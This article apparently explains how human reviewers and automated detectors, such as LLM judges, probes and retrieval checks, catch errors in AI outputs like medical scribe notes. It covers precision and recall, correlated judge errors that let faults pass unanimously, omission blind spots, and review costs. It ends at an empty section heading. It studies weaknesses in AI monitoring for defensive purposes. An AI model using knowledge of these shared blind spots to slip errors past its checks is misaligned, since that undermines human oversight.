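# Human review of AI outputs: cost, reliability and use where errors are serious

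## What human review of AI outputs is

Human review of AI outputs means that a person checks an AI model's output against evidence or expert knowledge, either to approve it or to label its errors. Hospitals, courts, public agencies, insurers and the organisations that test AI models all use some form of it. Many expect reviewers to catch whatever automated checks miss.

Medical notes illustrate the kinds of error a reviewer has to catch. An AI scribe is a program that drafts the clinical note from a consultation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. In one telephone consultation, the clinician says aloud that they would normally examine the patient but cannot, yet the note has a physical-examination section describing the rash. In another consultation, the clinician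 asks about allergies and the patient answers, but the note records a prescription and no allergy status. A doctor could be asked to sign a note that contains both faults.

The invented examination is an error of commission, meaning that something in the output is false or made up, while the lost allergy status is an error of omission, meaning that something is missing from the output that should be there. Errors of commission can be small. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patient charts, one of which had "severe" instead of "moderate" in its description of a narrowed heart valve. The physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations, the usual word for made-up content that reads fluently.

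A reviewer can check for errors of commission by looking for the support for each sentence in the note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that an omission leaves no sentence to check, so the reviewer has to start from the consultation and work out what the note should contain. This requires a standard for what matters, because a good summary leaves things out on purpose. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions, counts missing information as an omission only if it was in the reference text and was necessary for safe care.

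### Three jobs under one name

Most people probably picture human review as approval before use, in which a person reads each output and it takes effect only once that person accepts it. Ontario's government cited this kind of review when problems emerged with its purchase of AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a test in which every vendor received the same two simulated recordings. Notes from 12 of the 20 approved products named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, 9 products fabricated information, and 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one recording. The responsible minister replied that practitioners will always review the notes before a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*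 (2026). That review was only advisory, because guidelines told doctors to review the notes but the software did not require them to attest that they had done so.

Reviewers can also label a sample of outputs as sound or faulty to estimate how often the model errs. The clinicians who marked the Ontario vendors' notes did this with a very small sample. Labelling a sample does not correct errors in the outputs that nobody sampled, and the estimate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Fox and colleagues, who used AI models as the reviewers, report at least one verified failure in 31.3% of their notes. When they re-reviewed a fifth of the notes and changed only the instruction, the reviewers upheld 9.3% of the suspected errors under the strict version and 79.0% under the lenient one. Human audits probably have the same problem. In the audits that Fox and colleagues compare, omissions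 make up between 54% and 86% of all errors, and none of the auditors measured how much their review standard affected the count.

The remaining job is to settle cases that a machine has flagged. A detector passes suspicious outputs to a person, a step known as escalation, who decides whether the error is real. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to clean up 1,749 test items for fact-checking programs. Four language models checked every item. Where a model disagreed with the existing label, three other automated judges screened its reasoning. After this screening, 344 items went to human annotators, who spent about four minutes on each. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items and 68 items where the models were wrong.

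That spared people four-fifths of the reading. It also meant that a wrong label with which all four models agreed never came before a person, so the 117 is a minimum. Settling flags has another weakness, which Fox and colleagues are frank about. They gave an independent clinician 16 suspected errors without saying that their panel of models had rejected four of them, and the clinician judged all 16 genuine. A result like that cannot separate accurate flags from a reviewer who tends to accept flags. (Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence, is a hazard in approval work too.)

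Human review of AI outputs can mean approving each output before use, measuring the error rate, or checking flagged cases, and doing one does not necessarily accomplish the others. A clinic that approves every AI-written note learns nothing about the error rate unless someone records the corrections. Even if reviewers judge every flagged case correctly, there could be any number of errors in the cases that were not flagged.

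### How automated detectors work

An automated detector is a program that flags suspected errors in AI outputs without a person. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis) classifies 50 studies published between 2023 and 2025. Four approaches account for most detection methods, and many systems combine them.

The most common method, used in 17 of the 50 studies, is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to assess a model's output. The developer writes a rubric covering criteria such as accuracy, completeness and safety. The judge receives the rubric and the output, sometimes with the source material, and returns a score or a label. Some designs have the judge compare two outputs, or take a vote among several judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 medical studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain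 that LLM judges are appealing because expert annotation, though still the gold standard, is slow and expensive.

A consistency check asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ. It needs no labels or outside source. It is based on the assumption that answers vary more when the model invents a fact than when it has learned one. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues drew ten answers per question when they tested such methods in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025).

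A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. Some classifiers read the text, and others, called probes, read the model's internal activations as it generates the text. Human labels are costly, so developers often use an LLM judge to label the examples. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained its detectors this way. On 1,853 answers that people had labelled, the judge matched the human verdict 95.3% of the time, but it marked as wrong 8.5% of the answers that people had accepted. A classifier trained on such labels can learn the judge's biases as well as its correct judgments.

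Comparing the output with retrieved sources is the method closest to what a human fact-checker does. A program splits the output into single factual claims, searches the web, Wikipedia or a database for evidence on each claim, and checks whether the evidence supports it. A language model often does this last step, so the method overlaps with the LLM judge. The method checks only claims that appear in the output, so it does not detect omitted facts.

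### Recall, precision, false-alarm rate and prevalence

Four quantities describe how well a detector or a human reviewer does. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain an error (the counts are invented):

| | Output has an error | Output has no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Detector passes it | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

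Prevalence is the share of outputs that contain an error (here 100 of 1,000, or 10%). Recall is the share of errors that the detector finds (70 of 100, or 70%). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that contain an error (70 of 160, or about 44%). The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free outputs that the detector flags (90 of 900, or 10%).

Precision is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, but precision also depends on the prevalence of errors. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs contain an error, the same detector finds 7 of them and raises 99 false alarms. Its precision falls below 7%, although its recall and false-alarm rate have not changed. Anyone checking the flagged outputs will spend nearly all their time on sound ones.

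A poor detector can still have high recall. Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 answers, then compared those labels with the results of two automatic methods: an LLM judge and ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Both methods had a recall of 95.7%, but the judge's precision was 73.6% and ROUGE's was 40.1%, so most of the answers ROUGE flagged were fine.

The table also shows why nobody should read an error rate straight off a detector's flags. The detector flagged 16% of the outputs when 10% were faulty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a standard correction from medical screening, which in the terms used here reads:

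prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

With the counts above, (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) gives the true 10%. For this detector, the raw share is too high when prevalence is below 25% and too low when prevalence is above that. The formula requires the detector's recall and false-alarm rate, which Lee and colleagues estimate from a sample that people have labelled, so the uncertainty in that sample carries through to the result. If recall barely exceeds the false-alarm rate, the divisor is close to zero and small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that corrected figures are unstable in this case.

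### Why human labels are the reference, and what happens when they are wrong

In most research, partly by definition, a person decides which column of the table an output belongs in. Lee and colleagues define a model's true accuracy as the share of its responses that humans judge correct, and they assume that human disagreement is absent or already resolved.

Some evidence also supports the choice. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 900 AI answers to general-knowledge questions. Annotators first compared each answer with a reference answer and could then consult outside sources. Two people independently labelled 300 of the answers, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.808 on a scale where 1 is perfect. No automated method agreed with the human labels that well. Agreement shows that the two people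 applied the same standard, but both could still be wrong. The reference labels for the full 900 came from one annotator.

The standard used to label outputs can itself be wrong. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Middlemarch* and answers "George Eliot, who was born in 1819", but the reference answer is only "George Eliot". The date is true, but the reference does not contain it. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two criteria that would label this answer differently. Under reference faithfulness, an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains any claim the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it counts only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific, checkable claim is false. Automated labellers often apply the faithfulness test when the purpose is to find falsehoods, so they penalise correct detail. For most combinations of judge and answering model, rewriting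 the judge's prompt around factual correctness brought its labels closer to the human ones. When a model summarises a supplied document, however, faithfulness may be what the reader wants.

A program that judges an item correctly loses a point if the reference label is wrong. When Seo and colleagues fixed the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small specialised fact-checker, fell from second to fifth of nine programs. Every program's score rose, by roughly 8 to 13 points out of 100. Some of that rise is suspect, because people re-examined only items that language models had disputed, which favours programs that reason like those models. For this reason, the ranking leaves out the four models that flagged the items, but it includes models related to them.

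A reference written by an expert can also be unreliable. Researchers commonly score AI scribes against notes that clinicians wrote for the same consultations. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. Their test was stricter than ordinary clinical practice, where a short note can be a good one. But if a scribe correctly recorded a fact that the clinician had left out, comparison with the clinician's note would make that fact look invented.

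### The claim about people and blind spots

The argument for putting human reviewers underneath the automated detectors is that a person's errors do not come from the model's training, so a person can find errors that the model and detectors built from similar models all miss. A class of error that an instrument systematically fails to detect is called a blind spot. If people mislabel, overlook and disagree, the argument cannot depend on their accuracy. A tired reviewer could miss more errors than an LLM judge does and still be useful, provided the two miss errors in different outputs.

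Stated that way, the claim can be tested, and it could fail in several ways. People and models might err on the same items more often than chance would predict, which is what "correlated errors" means. Human errors do overlap with one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that a panel of ten people carries as much information as four to six independent votes, compared with about two for a panel of nine LLM judges. Models also learn from text that people wrote, so a reviewer can share a popular misconception with the model's training data. TruthfulQA, one of the question sets that Valjakka and colleagues used, consists of questions designed to draw out such misconceptions. A reviewer who reads the model's answer before forming a view may also adopt its mistake.

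The stronger claim that *only* people are free of the model's blind spots is harder to defend. A program that looks up a drug name in an official register may have faults, such as an outdated register, but like a person's faults, these do not come from the model's training.

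## Why automated detectors miss the same errors

An LLM judge often has the same tendencies as the model whose output it checks, because developers train both on much the same public text and refine both with similar methods. If a falsehood is common in that text, the model may reproduce it and the judge may accept it because it would have given the same answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models make the same mistake. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and questions that mostly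 had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Random choice is a lenient comparison because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to both people and models, and the study has no human test-takers. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models shared more wrong answers when they had the same developer, a similar size or the same architecture. Accurate models also shared more wrong answers than weak ones did, even when they came from different developers, so a better judge may not solve the problem.

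When a judge and the model it grades make the same errors, the judge can overstate the model's score. In an invented example, the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the model answers 60 correctly. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. The judge gives credit whenever the model's answer matches its own. If they choose the same wrong answer on 9 of the 15, the reported score is 64, and 9 of the model's 40 errors pass as correct. If they chose the same wrong answer on only 5, the reported score would be 60, the true score.

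Kim and colleagues found this inflation when they used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It tended to underrate more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A judge with a source document or a detailed rubric has more to check answers against than these judges had.

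### How many independent votes a panel contains

A common remedy is to use several judges and take a vote. If each judge is right more often than not and their errors are independent, adding judges makes the majority vote more reliable. Kohli tested how far a panel of nine models from seven developers meets that condition. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs in the main test had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct.

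For each judge, this gives a list of 1,000 entries that records where it was wrong. The correlation between two such lists is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The average over all 36 pairs of judges was 0.391. Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes with a formula from survey sampling:

n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

Here k is the number of judges. Averaging k independent judges divides the random variation in the panel's error rate by k. Correlated judges reduce it less, and n_eff is the number of independent judges that would reduce it by the same amount. Nine judges count as nine if they are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. For Kohli's panel, n_eff is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. It cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, however many similar judges join the panel. Five judges already give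 an n_eff of 1.96.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but made errors independently, the majority was right on about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

If a system escalates only disputed items, a person never reviews the unanimous verdicts. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

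Better ways of counting votes barely helped. Kohli tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error tendencies from the pattern of agreement, and accuracy on the main test fell to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their known accuracy gave 72.2%. Across four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with overlapping errors, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. On 51 items all nine judges were wrong, so no method had a correct vote to count. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94.

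Some of these shared errors may reflect ambiguous items rather than mistakes by the judges. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge missed, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the "correct" label. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result, because Kohli found 1.99 effective votes on a different task where each item had a fixed answer.

Kohli's estimate that a panel of ten people provides 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes rests on weaker evidence. By the same formula, it implies a mean correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from the pooled answers, treating annotators as interchangeable, rather than using an actual group of ten people. Colleagues who trained together or discuss their cases could easily share more errors than people drawn at random from a crowd.

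The answer key also favours people, because the human majority defines what is correct and a mistake that most people make counts as the right answer. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 items on which the best models had disagreed with human annotators, and found the annotators at fault in a significant portion of them. According to the paper, annotators may also have been wrong on items where the models agreed with them, which nobody had checked. People's errors plausibly overlap less than models' errors do, but Kohli's figures do not establish by how much. A fair test would have the same people label every item and would score people and models against a key that neither had produced.

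### Newer judges and judges of a different design

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer ones from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judged which of two responses was better and was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes amounted to 1.4 effective votes. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, while three independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 98%.

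Hossain and colleagues also built a panel of ten judges by prompting five small open-weight models (models anyone can download) in two ways each. This panel had a correlation of 0.21 and about 3.5 effective votes, yet its majority was right on only 60% of the same 400 pairs. Choosing a panel by its effective votes would have meant choosing the worse one, because the number measures how much votes overlap, not how good they are. In a constructed test where a subgroup of judges failed together, the effective votes implied by the panel's verdicts even rose from 3.4 to 6.0 as its majority decisions became less reliable.

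Ignoring the overlap can change the result of an evaluation. In up to 28% of comparisons between two sets of responses, one set looked significantly better when every vote counted as separate evidence, but not when each item counted once.

Automated detectors can make the same errors even when their designs differ. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. From each of seven question sets, they took the 12 errors about which one decision model, Jev, was most confident. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts on these 84 items, or 96.0%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected rate would have been 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer on comparable items. For the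 other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the observed and expected rates were 86.5% and 47.9%.

These percentages probably overstate the number of real shared mistakes. Several people rated 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and they disagreed among themselves on 62. The human raters also worked from each benchmark's own instructions, while the machines received rewritten criteria, so all the machines may have lacked the same guidance. The Decider is also less independent than its design suggests, because its developers used a GPT-5.6 model to label some of its training examples. Rao and Callison-Burch say their data cannot separate these explanations from shared training.

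Nobody has isolated the reason automated detectors miss the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for the difficulty of the items hardly changed the correlation between the newer judges on one dataset and lowered it only slightly on another. They also fine-tuned three small models to test whether one common training method makes errors more alike, but the correlation fell slightly. Shared training data remains the most obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect.

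Voting can still help when judges' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes by Kohli's formula, but it outperformed each of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt did. Model family made much less difference in Kohli's panel.

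### Errors that leave nothing to check

Detectors can also miss an error because they are not given the evidence that reveals it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the question, although one gave a price range per square foot. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but it flagged the error when it was also given the passages.

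A better model does not make up for the missing source. Kumar and colleagues at the AI company Hosho compared three judge models whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all three scored between 0.56 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.77 and 0.80 with it. A person who saw only the answer would have faced the same limit, so the problem comes from how the check is set up and is easy to fix.

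Omissions are harder to catch, because a judge can miss them even when it has the source. Fox and colleagues tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* with 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was complete when checked against a list of facts from the consultation. The other was identical except for one planted error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in 202. The judge read the transcript and scored each note. The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the faulty note scored lower than the complete one, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give about 0.5.

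Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on commissions and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Four of the eight had instructions to check only that the transcript supported the note, so low omission scores were expected from them. The other four also had to look for missing information, but they scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions. Judges from a second model family showed the same imbalance.

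Automated detectors probably miss omissions because an omission leaves no sentence to check. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, an earlier test outside medicine, in which models were much worse at finding deleted text than inserted text, even with both versions in view. AbsenceBench attributes this to the way models process text by linking each piece to others, since a gap gives them nothing to link to. When each gap was marked with a placeholder, the models made up much of the difference. Reviewers can't use this fix, because they would have to find the omission before they knew where to put the placeholder.

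What did help was to break up the question. The detector first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, about 38 per consultation, and then checks whether the note records each one. "Is anything missing?" becomes a series of questions such as whether the note mentions the clindamycin allergy. Fox and colleagues tried this as a chain of separate steps and as a single long prompt with room for the model to reason:

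| Detector | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge giving a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best ordinary judge answering yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List and check, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts raised its paired discrimination on omissions only from 0.57 to 0.63 when it still gave one overall score. With a separate verdict on each fact, it reached 0.79. The version in separate steps cost $0.45 per note, against about $0.05 for the single prompt, but each of its flags includes the missing fact, so a person can check it quickly.

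Both versions still miss most omissions. When a fact was missing from its proper place but still appeared under another heading, the chain of steps caught none of 57 cases and the single prompt caught 4. The chain is also poor at spotting invented content, because an extra false sentence does not remove any fact from the list. On notes from real products, where more than one thing may be missing, false alarms rose to 22% for the chain and 44% for the single prompt. The researchers reset the threshold only for the single prompt, which then flagged 32% of the notes with an omission and 5% of those with no known error.

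Fox and colleagues could profit from a finding that ordinary judges fail and a more elaborate method works. The lead author's contact address is at Composo, a company that evaluates AI outputs, and one of the judges they tested is the one they run in production. However, that judge did badly, scoring 0.52 on omissions, and they have released the notes, prompts and verdicts. The listing method also resembles the way they built the benchmark, which may have given it an advantage, although a cruder fact-listing method with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well.

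Missing omissions more often than other errors seems to be a problem with automated detectors more than with reviewing in general. In one experiment with AI-drafted messages, physicians missed most omissions, but they missed other errors about as often.

### Evidence that different models catch different errors

Automated detectors differ in some of the errors they miss, so several together can catch more than the best one alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering a passage and some by deleting one, and gave the papers to several general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, while all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times did not uncover additional errors, so the gain came from differences between systems.

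This contradicts Kohli less than it seems to, because Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it, while Kohli's panel had to reach a majority. Models that make most of the same mistakes can still differ enough to lengthen a combined list of reported errors. A longer list also brings more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The eleven systems in the published results made 3,641 comments on the ten papers. Many must be duplicates and some are probably wrong, but a person would have to sort them.

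In Litvak's test, all eleven systems also missed the same seven planted errors, all of them omissions. If the systems had missed errors independently, and every error had been equally hard to find, the chance of even one error escaping all eleven would have been below 2%. One paper, for instance, had lost its statements about registering the study in advance and reporting every measure, and no system commented on their absence. Litvak expects that a careful reviewer would have asked about them, but the test included no human reviewers. A language model also matched the systems' comments to the planted errors, and only a few cases were checked by hand.

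*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more cautious version of the same finding. A model wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the second reviewer may have helped because it was different or simply because it was good at finding errors. A weaker outside model gave no advantage over the original one.

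A second model is often worth paying for when someone wants a list of possible errors to investigate. It is much riskier to conclude that an output is sound because several models found no errors, especially when something may be missing from it.

### Checks that contain no language model

Some checks use no language model. A program can look up a drug name in a register or apply fixed rules to an output, and real-world outcomes sometimes show whether an output was right. Each of these checks covers only a narrow question.

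A proof checker confirms that every step of a formal mathematical proof follows from the rules. If it accepts the proof, the stated theorem holds, no matter which model wrote the proof. But it cannot check whether the theorem is the one that anybody wanted. Suppose someone asks for a proof that a sorting program works, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement. A person has to notice that the requirement to keep all the items is missing. Most AI outputs, such as discharge summaries or legal briefs, have no formal version to check.

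Executable tests run code, or apply a rule to a text, and compare the result with the expected one. They can reveal damage that an LLM judge causes. Kumar and colleagues had a model answer requests whose requirements a program could check, then revise its answers using a judge's feedback. When the judge had not seen the task, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When they only told the model to revise, it met 87%, and when they gave it the program's list of failures, it met 90%.

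A test covers only the cases its author thought of, and code can pass all its tests and still fail a human review. If a language model writes both the code and the tests, a misreading of the task can end up in both.

A database lookup compares a name, number or citation in the output with a record. It is good at catching things that do not exist, such as an invented court case, but it does not show whether a real item is the right one. A wrong drug in an AI scribe's note, like those in the Ontario test, passes a lookup in a drug register if the drug exists. A lookup can find some omissions if it starts from the record, for example by searching the note for each allergy in the patient's file. It cannot find a missing allergy that the patient mentioned for the first time in the consultation.

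Lookups and rules also work poorly on ordinary language, where the same fact can take many forms. Developers often use a language model to extract the facts, which reintroduces its errors. A smaller trained model is sometimes a compromise. Kumar and colleagues tested one that only decides whether one statement follows from another. When answers stayed close to their source, it found slightly more errors than an LLM judge, with a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase, it was barely better than chance.

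Real outcomes can test a prediction without a judge. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models to estimate the probability of the events in 568 yes-or-no questions and compared their forecasts with what had happened. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. A biased answer key can't explain this correlation, because the answers came from real events. Part of it does come from the measure itself, since a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Spiro compares the result with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but took that range from a 2014 publication rather than measuring it on these questions.

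Spiro also found a hint that people and models may be biased on the same topics. Before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors across five subject areas, though five areas are too few to rule out chance. If the pattern is real, a human reviewer could share the models' biases.

The outcome is usually known only after someone has relied on the output, and many outputs never have a clear outcome. A patient may recover despite a wrong note, and an unlikely event can happen after a good forecast gave it a low probability.

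The claim that only people are free of the model's blind spots is therefore false wherever someone can state in advance what requirements a correct output must meet. It is more persuasive where those requirements are hard to state, such as when judging whether a note has left out something that matters for a particular patient. Even there, the evidence so far shows only that machines perform poorly, not that a human reviewer will notice what they miss.

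## Deciding what to review and what it will cost

A person may notice that a patient's note leaves out an allergy when every automated detector has missed the omission, but only if they are paid to read that note. Few organisations can afford to have people read everything their AI models produce, so they have to choose which outputs to check and which to release unread. The choice depends on how much harm an error would do, how long a check takes and how common errors are.

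### Sorting outputs before anyone reads them

Programs should check whatever they can before a person reviews the output. A proof checker, a test suite or a lookup in a drug register costs very little per output and does not get tired. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that do scientific research and finds the clearest successes where an automatic check, not the model's own judgment, determined which results to keep.

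A mechanical check usually removes only one question, so the reviewer of a note still has to ask whether the doctor prescribed each drug.

Sometimes the person who submits the work can do the checking. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, invites outsiders to report security flaws. After a surge in weak AI-assisted reports, it began to require a working proof of concept, which shows that an attacker could use the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

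People have limited time to review the remaining outputs. They should prioritize those where an error could do serious, irreversible harm and nobody later in the process is likely to notice the error before it does harm.

Severity depends on what people will do with the output, not on how wrong the text looks. In the chart summary, one wrong word, "severe" instead of "moderate", could affect a decision about heart surgery. Reversibility varies just as much, from a faulty code change that a developer can often withdraw within minutes to a dose that a patient has swallowed, which nobody can take back.

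The chance that someone will notice an error is easier to overlook. People notice a wrong appointment time when the patient turns up, but they may not notice a missing allergy until the patient reacts to a drug.

Some invented cases show how the ranking might work:

| Output | Harm from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Will someone notice in time? | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses in a discharge letter | Serious | Not once the patient takes the drug | Probably not | Review every letter |
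| Replies to routine billing questions | Small | Yes, with a refund | Often, because customers complain | Review a sample |
| Notes of an internal meeting | Very small | Yes | Usually, because attendees read them | No routine review |

The ranking has to rely on features visible without reading the output, such as the type of document or the action that will follow. Otherwise, sorting the outputs would take as much work as reviewing them. Engineers do a similar ranking in failure mode and effects analysis, which scores each possible fault for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.

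The curl project had to make this kind of choice in October 2026. curl is free software for transferring data that runs inside phones, cars and many online services, and its maintainers assess every report of a security flaw. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, lead developer Stenberg (2026) explains that the team will now handle only flaws of high or critical severity in private. People have to report lesser flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. The first sort takes little effort, because the team could quickly place more than 90% of recent submissions below high severity.

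Attackers learn about the lesser flaws sooner under this policy, which Stenberg accepts because those flaws do limited damage. He also thinks researchers are unlikely to report a serious flaw as minor, since they almost never understate what they have found. An organisation that lets a model rate the risk of its own outputs cannot assume that the model will understate risk so rarely.

Full review makes sense where a single error could do serious, lasting harm and would not otherwise be caught in time. Reviewing a sample is enough where individual errors are tolerable and the organisation mainly needs to know how common they are. If finding the errors would cost more than the damage they do, it is reasonable to skip routine review, though an occasional sample will show whether the model has got worse.

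### The cost of reading everything

The basic cost of a review is simple to work out:

cost = outputs × minutes per output ÷ 60 × hourly cost × reviewers per output

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs a day, one reviewer spends 4 minutes on each, and an hour of the reviewer's time costs $60. Reviewing every output takes 667 hours and costs $40,000 a day. If each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the job needs about 111 people. Adding a second reviewer for each output doubles the cost. This estimate leaves out training, management and time spent settling disagreements, so the real cost would be higher.

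Each check costs $4, but each error found costs much more. Checking 10,000 outputs a day costs $40,000. If 1% of the outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 70% of them, they find 70 errors a day at about $570 each. If only 0.1% contain an error, they find 7 at about $5,700 each. As a model gets more accurate, the daily cost of review stays the same, but reviewers find fewer errors.

A check pays for itself when the harm it prevents is worth more than the check:

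prevalence × chance that nobody else notices × cost of the harm × recall > cost of the check

Suppose 1% of some type of output contains an error, 90% of those errors go unnoticed, and each unnoticed error does $10,000 of damage. A $4 review that catches 70% of these errors then prevents $63 of damage per output, on average. If instead 10% of outputs contain an error, but only a fifth of the errors go unnoticed and each does $50 of damage, the same review prevents 70 cents of damage and loses money, even though errors are ten times as common. Deciding not to review an output implicitly limits what preventing an error is worth, even when the error could harm a patient and many people would dislike putting a price on that harm.

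Four minutes is a realistic time for checking a short factual item. Annotators spent about that long on each disputed label they settled for Seo and colleagues. Professional work takes much longer to review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that experts needed 109 minutes on average to grade a finished task from GDPval, an OpenAI test built from tasks in dozens of occupations, including law and software development. Doing one of these tasks by hand took them 404 minutes on average. Some checks also need several people. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimates that every security report to curl occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each.

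| Item | Total time | Cost at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed fact-checking label | 4 minutes per annotator | $4 per annotator |
| Professional task in GDPval | 109 minutes | $109 |
| Security report to curl in 2025 | 1.5 to 12 hours | $90 to $720 |

The single hourly rate only makes the times comparable. A surgeon or senior lawyer costs far more than $60 an hour, and a crowd worker on a labelling website usually costs far less.

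Researchers began automating fact-checking early on because human checks were expensive. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people check the individual facts in AI-written biographies against Wikipedia, then built a program to do the same. They used it to score 6,500 texts and estimated that human checks would have cost $26,000, or $4 per text. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SAFE, a program that looks up each fact with a search engine. SAFE was more than 20 times cheaper than human annotators and agreed with them on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76, so cheap human labels were a weak standard for evaluating it. Neither program detects facts that a text leaves out.

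### Sampling for rare errors

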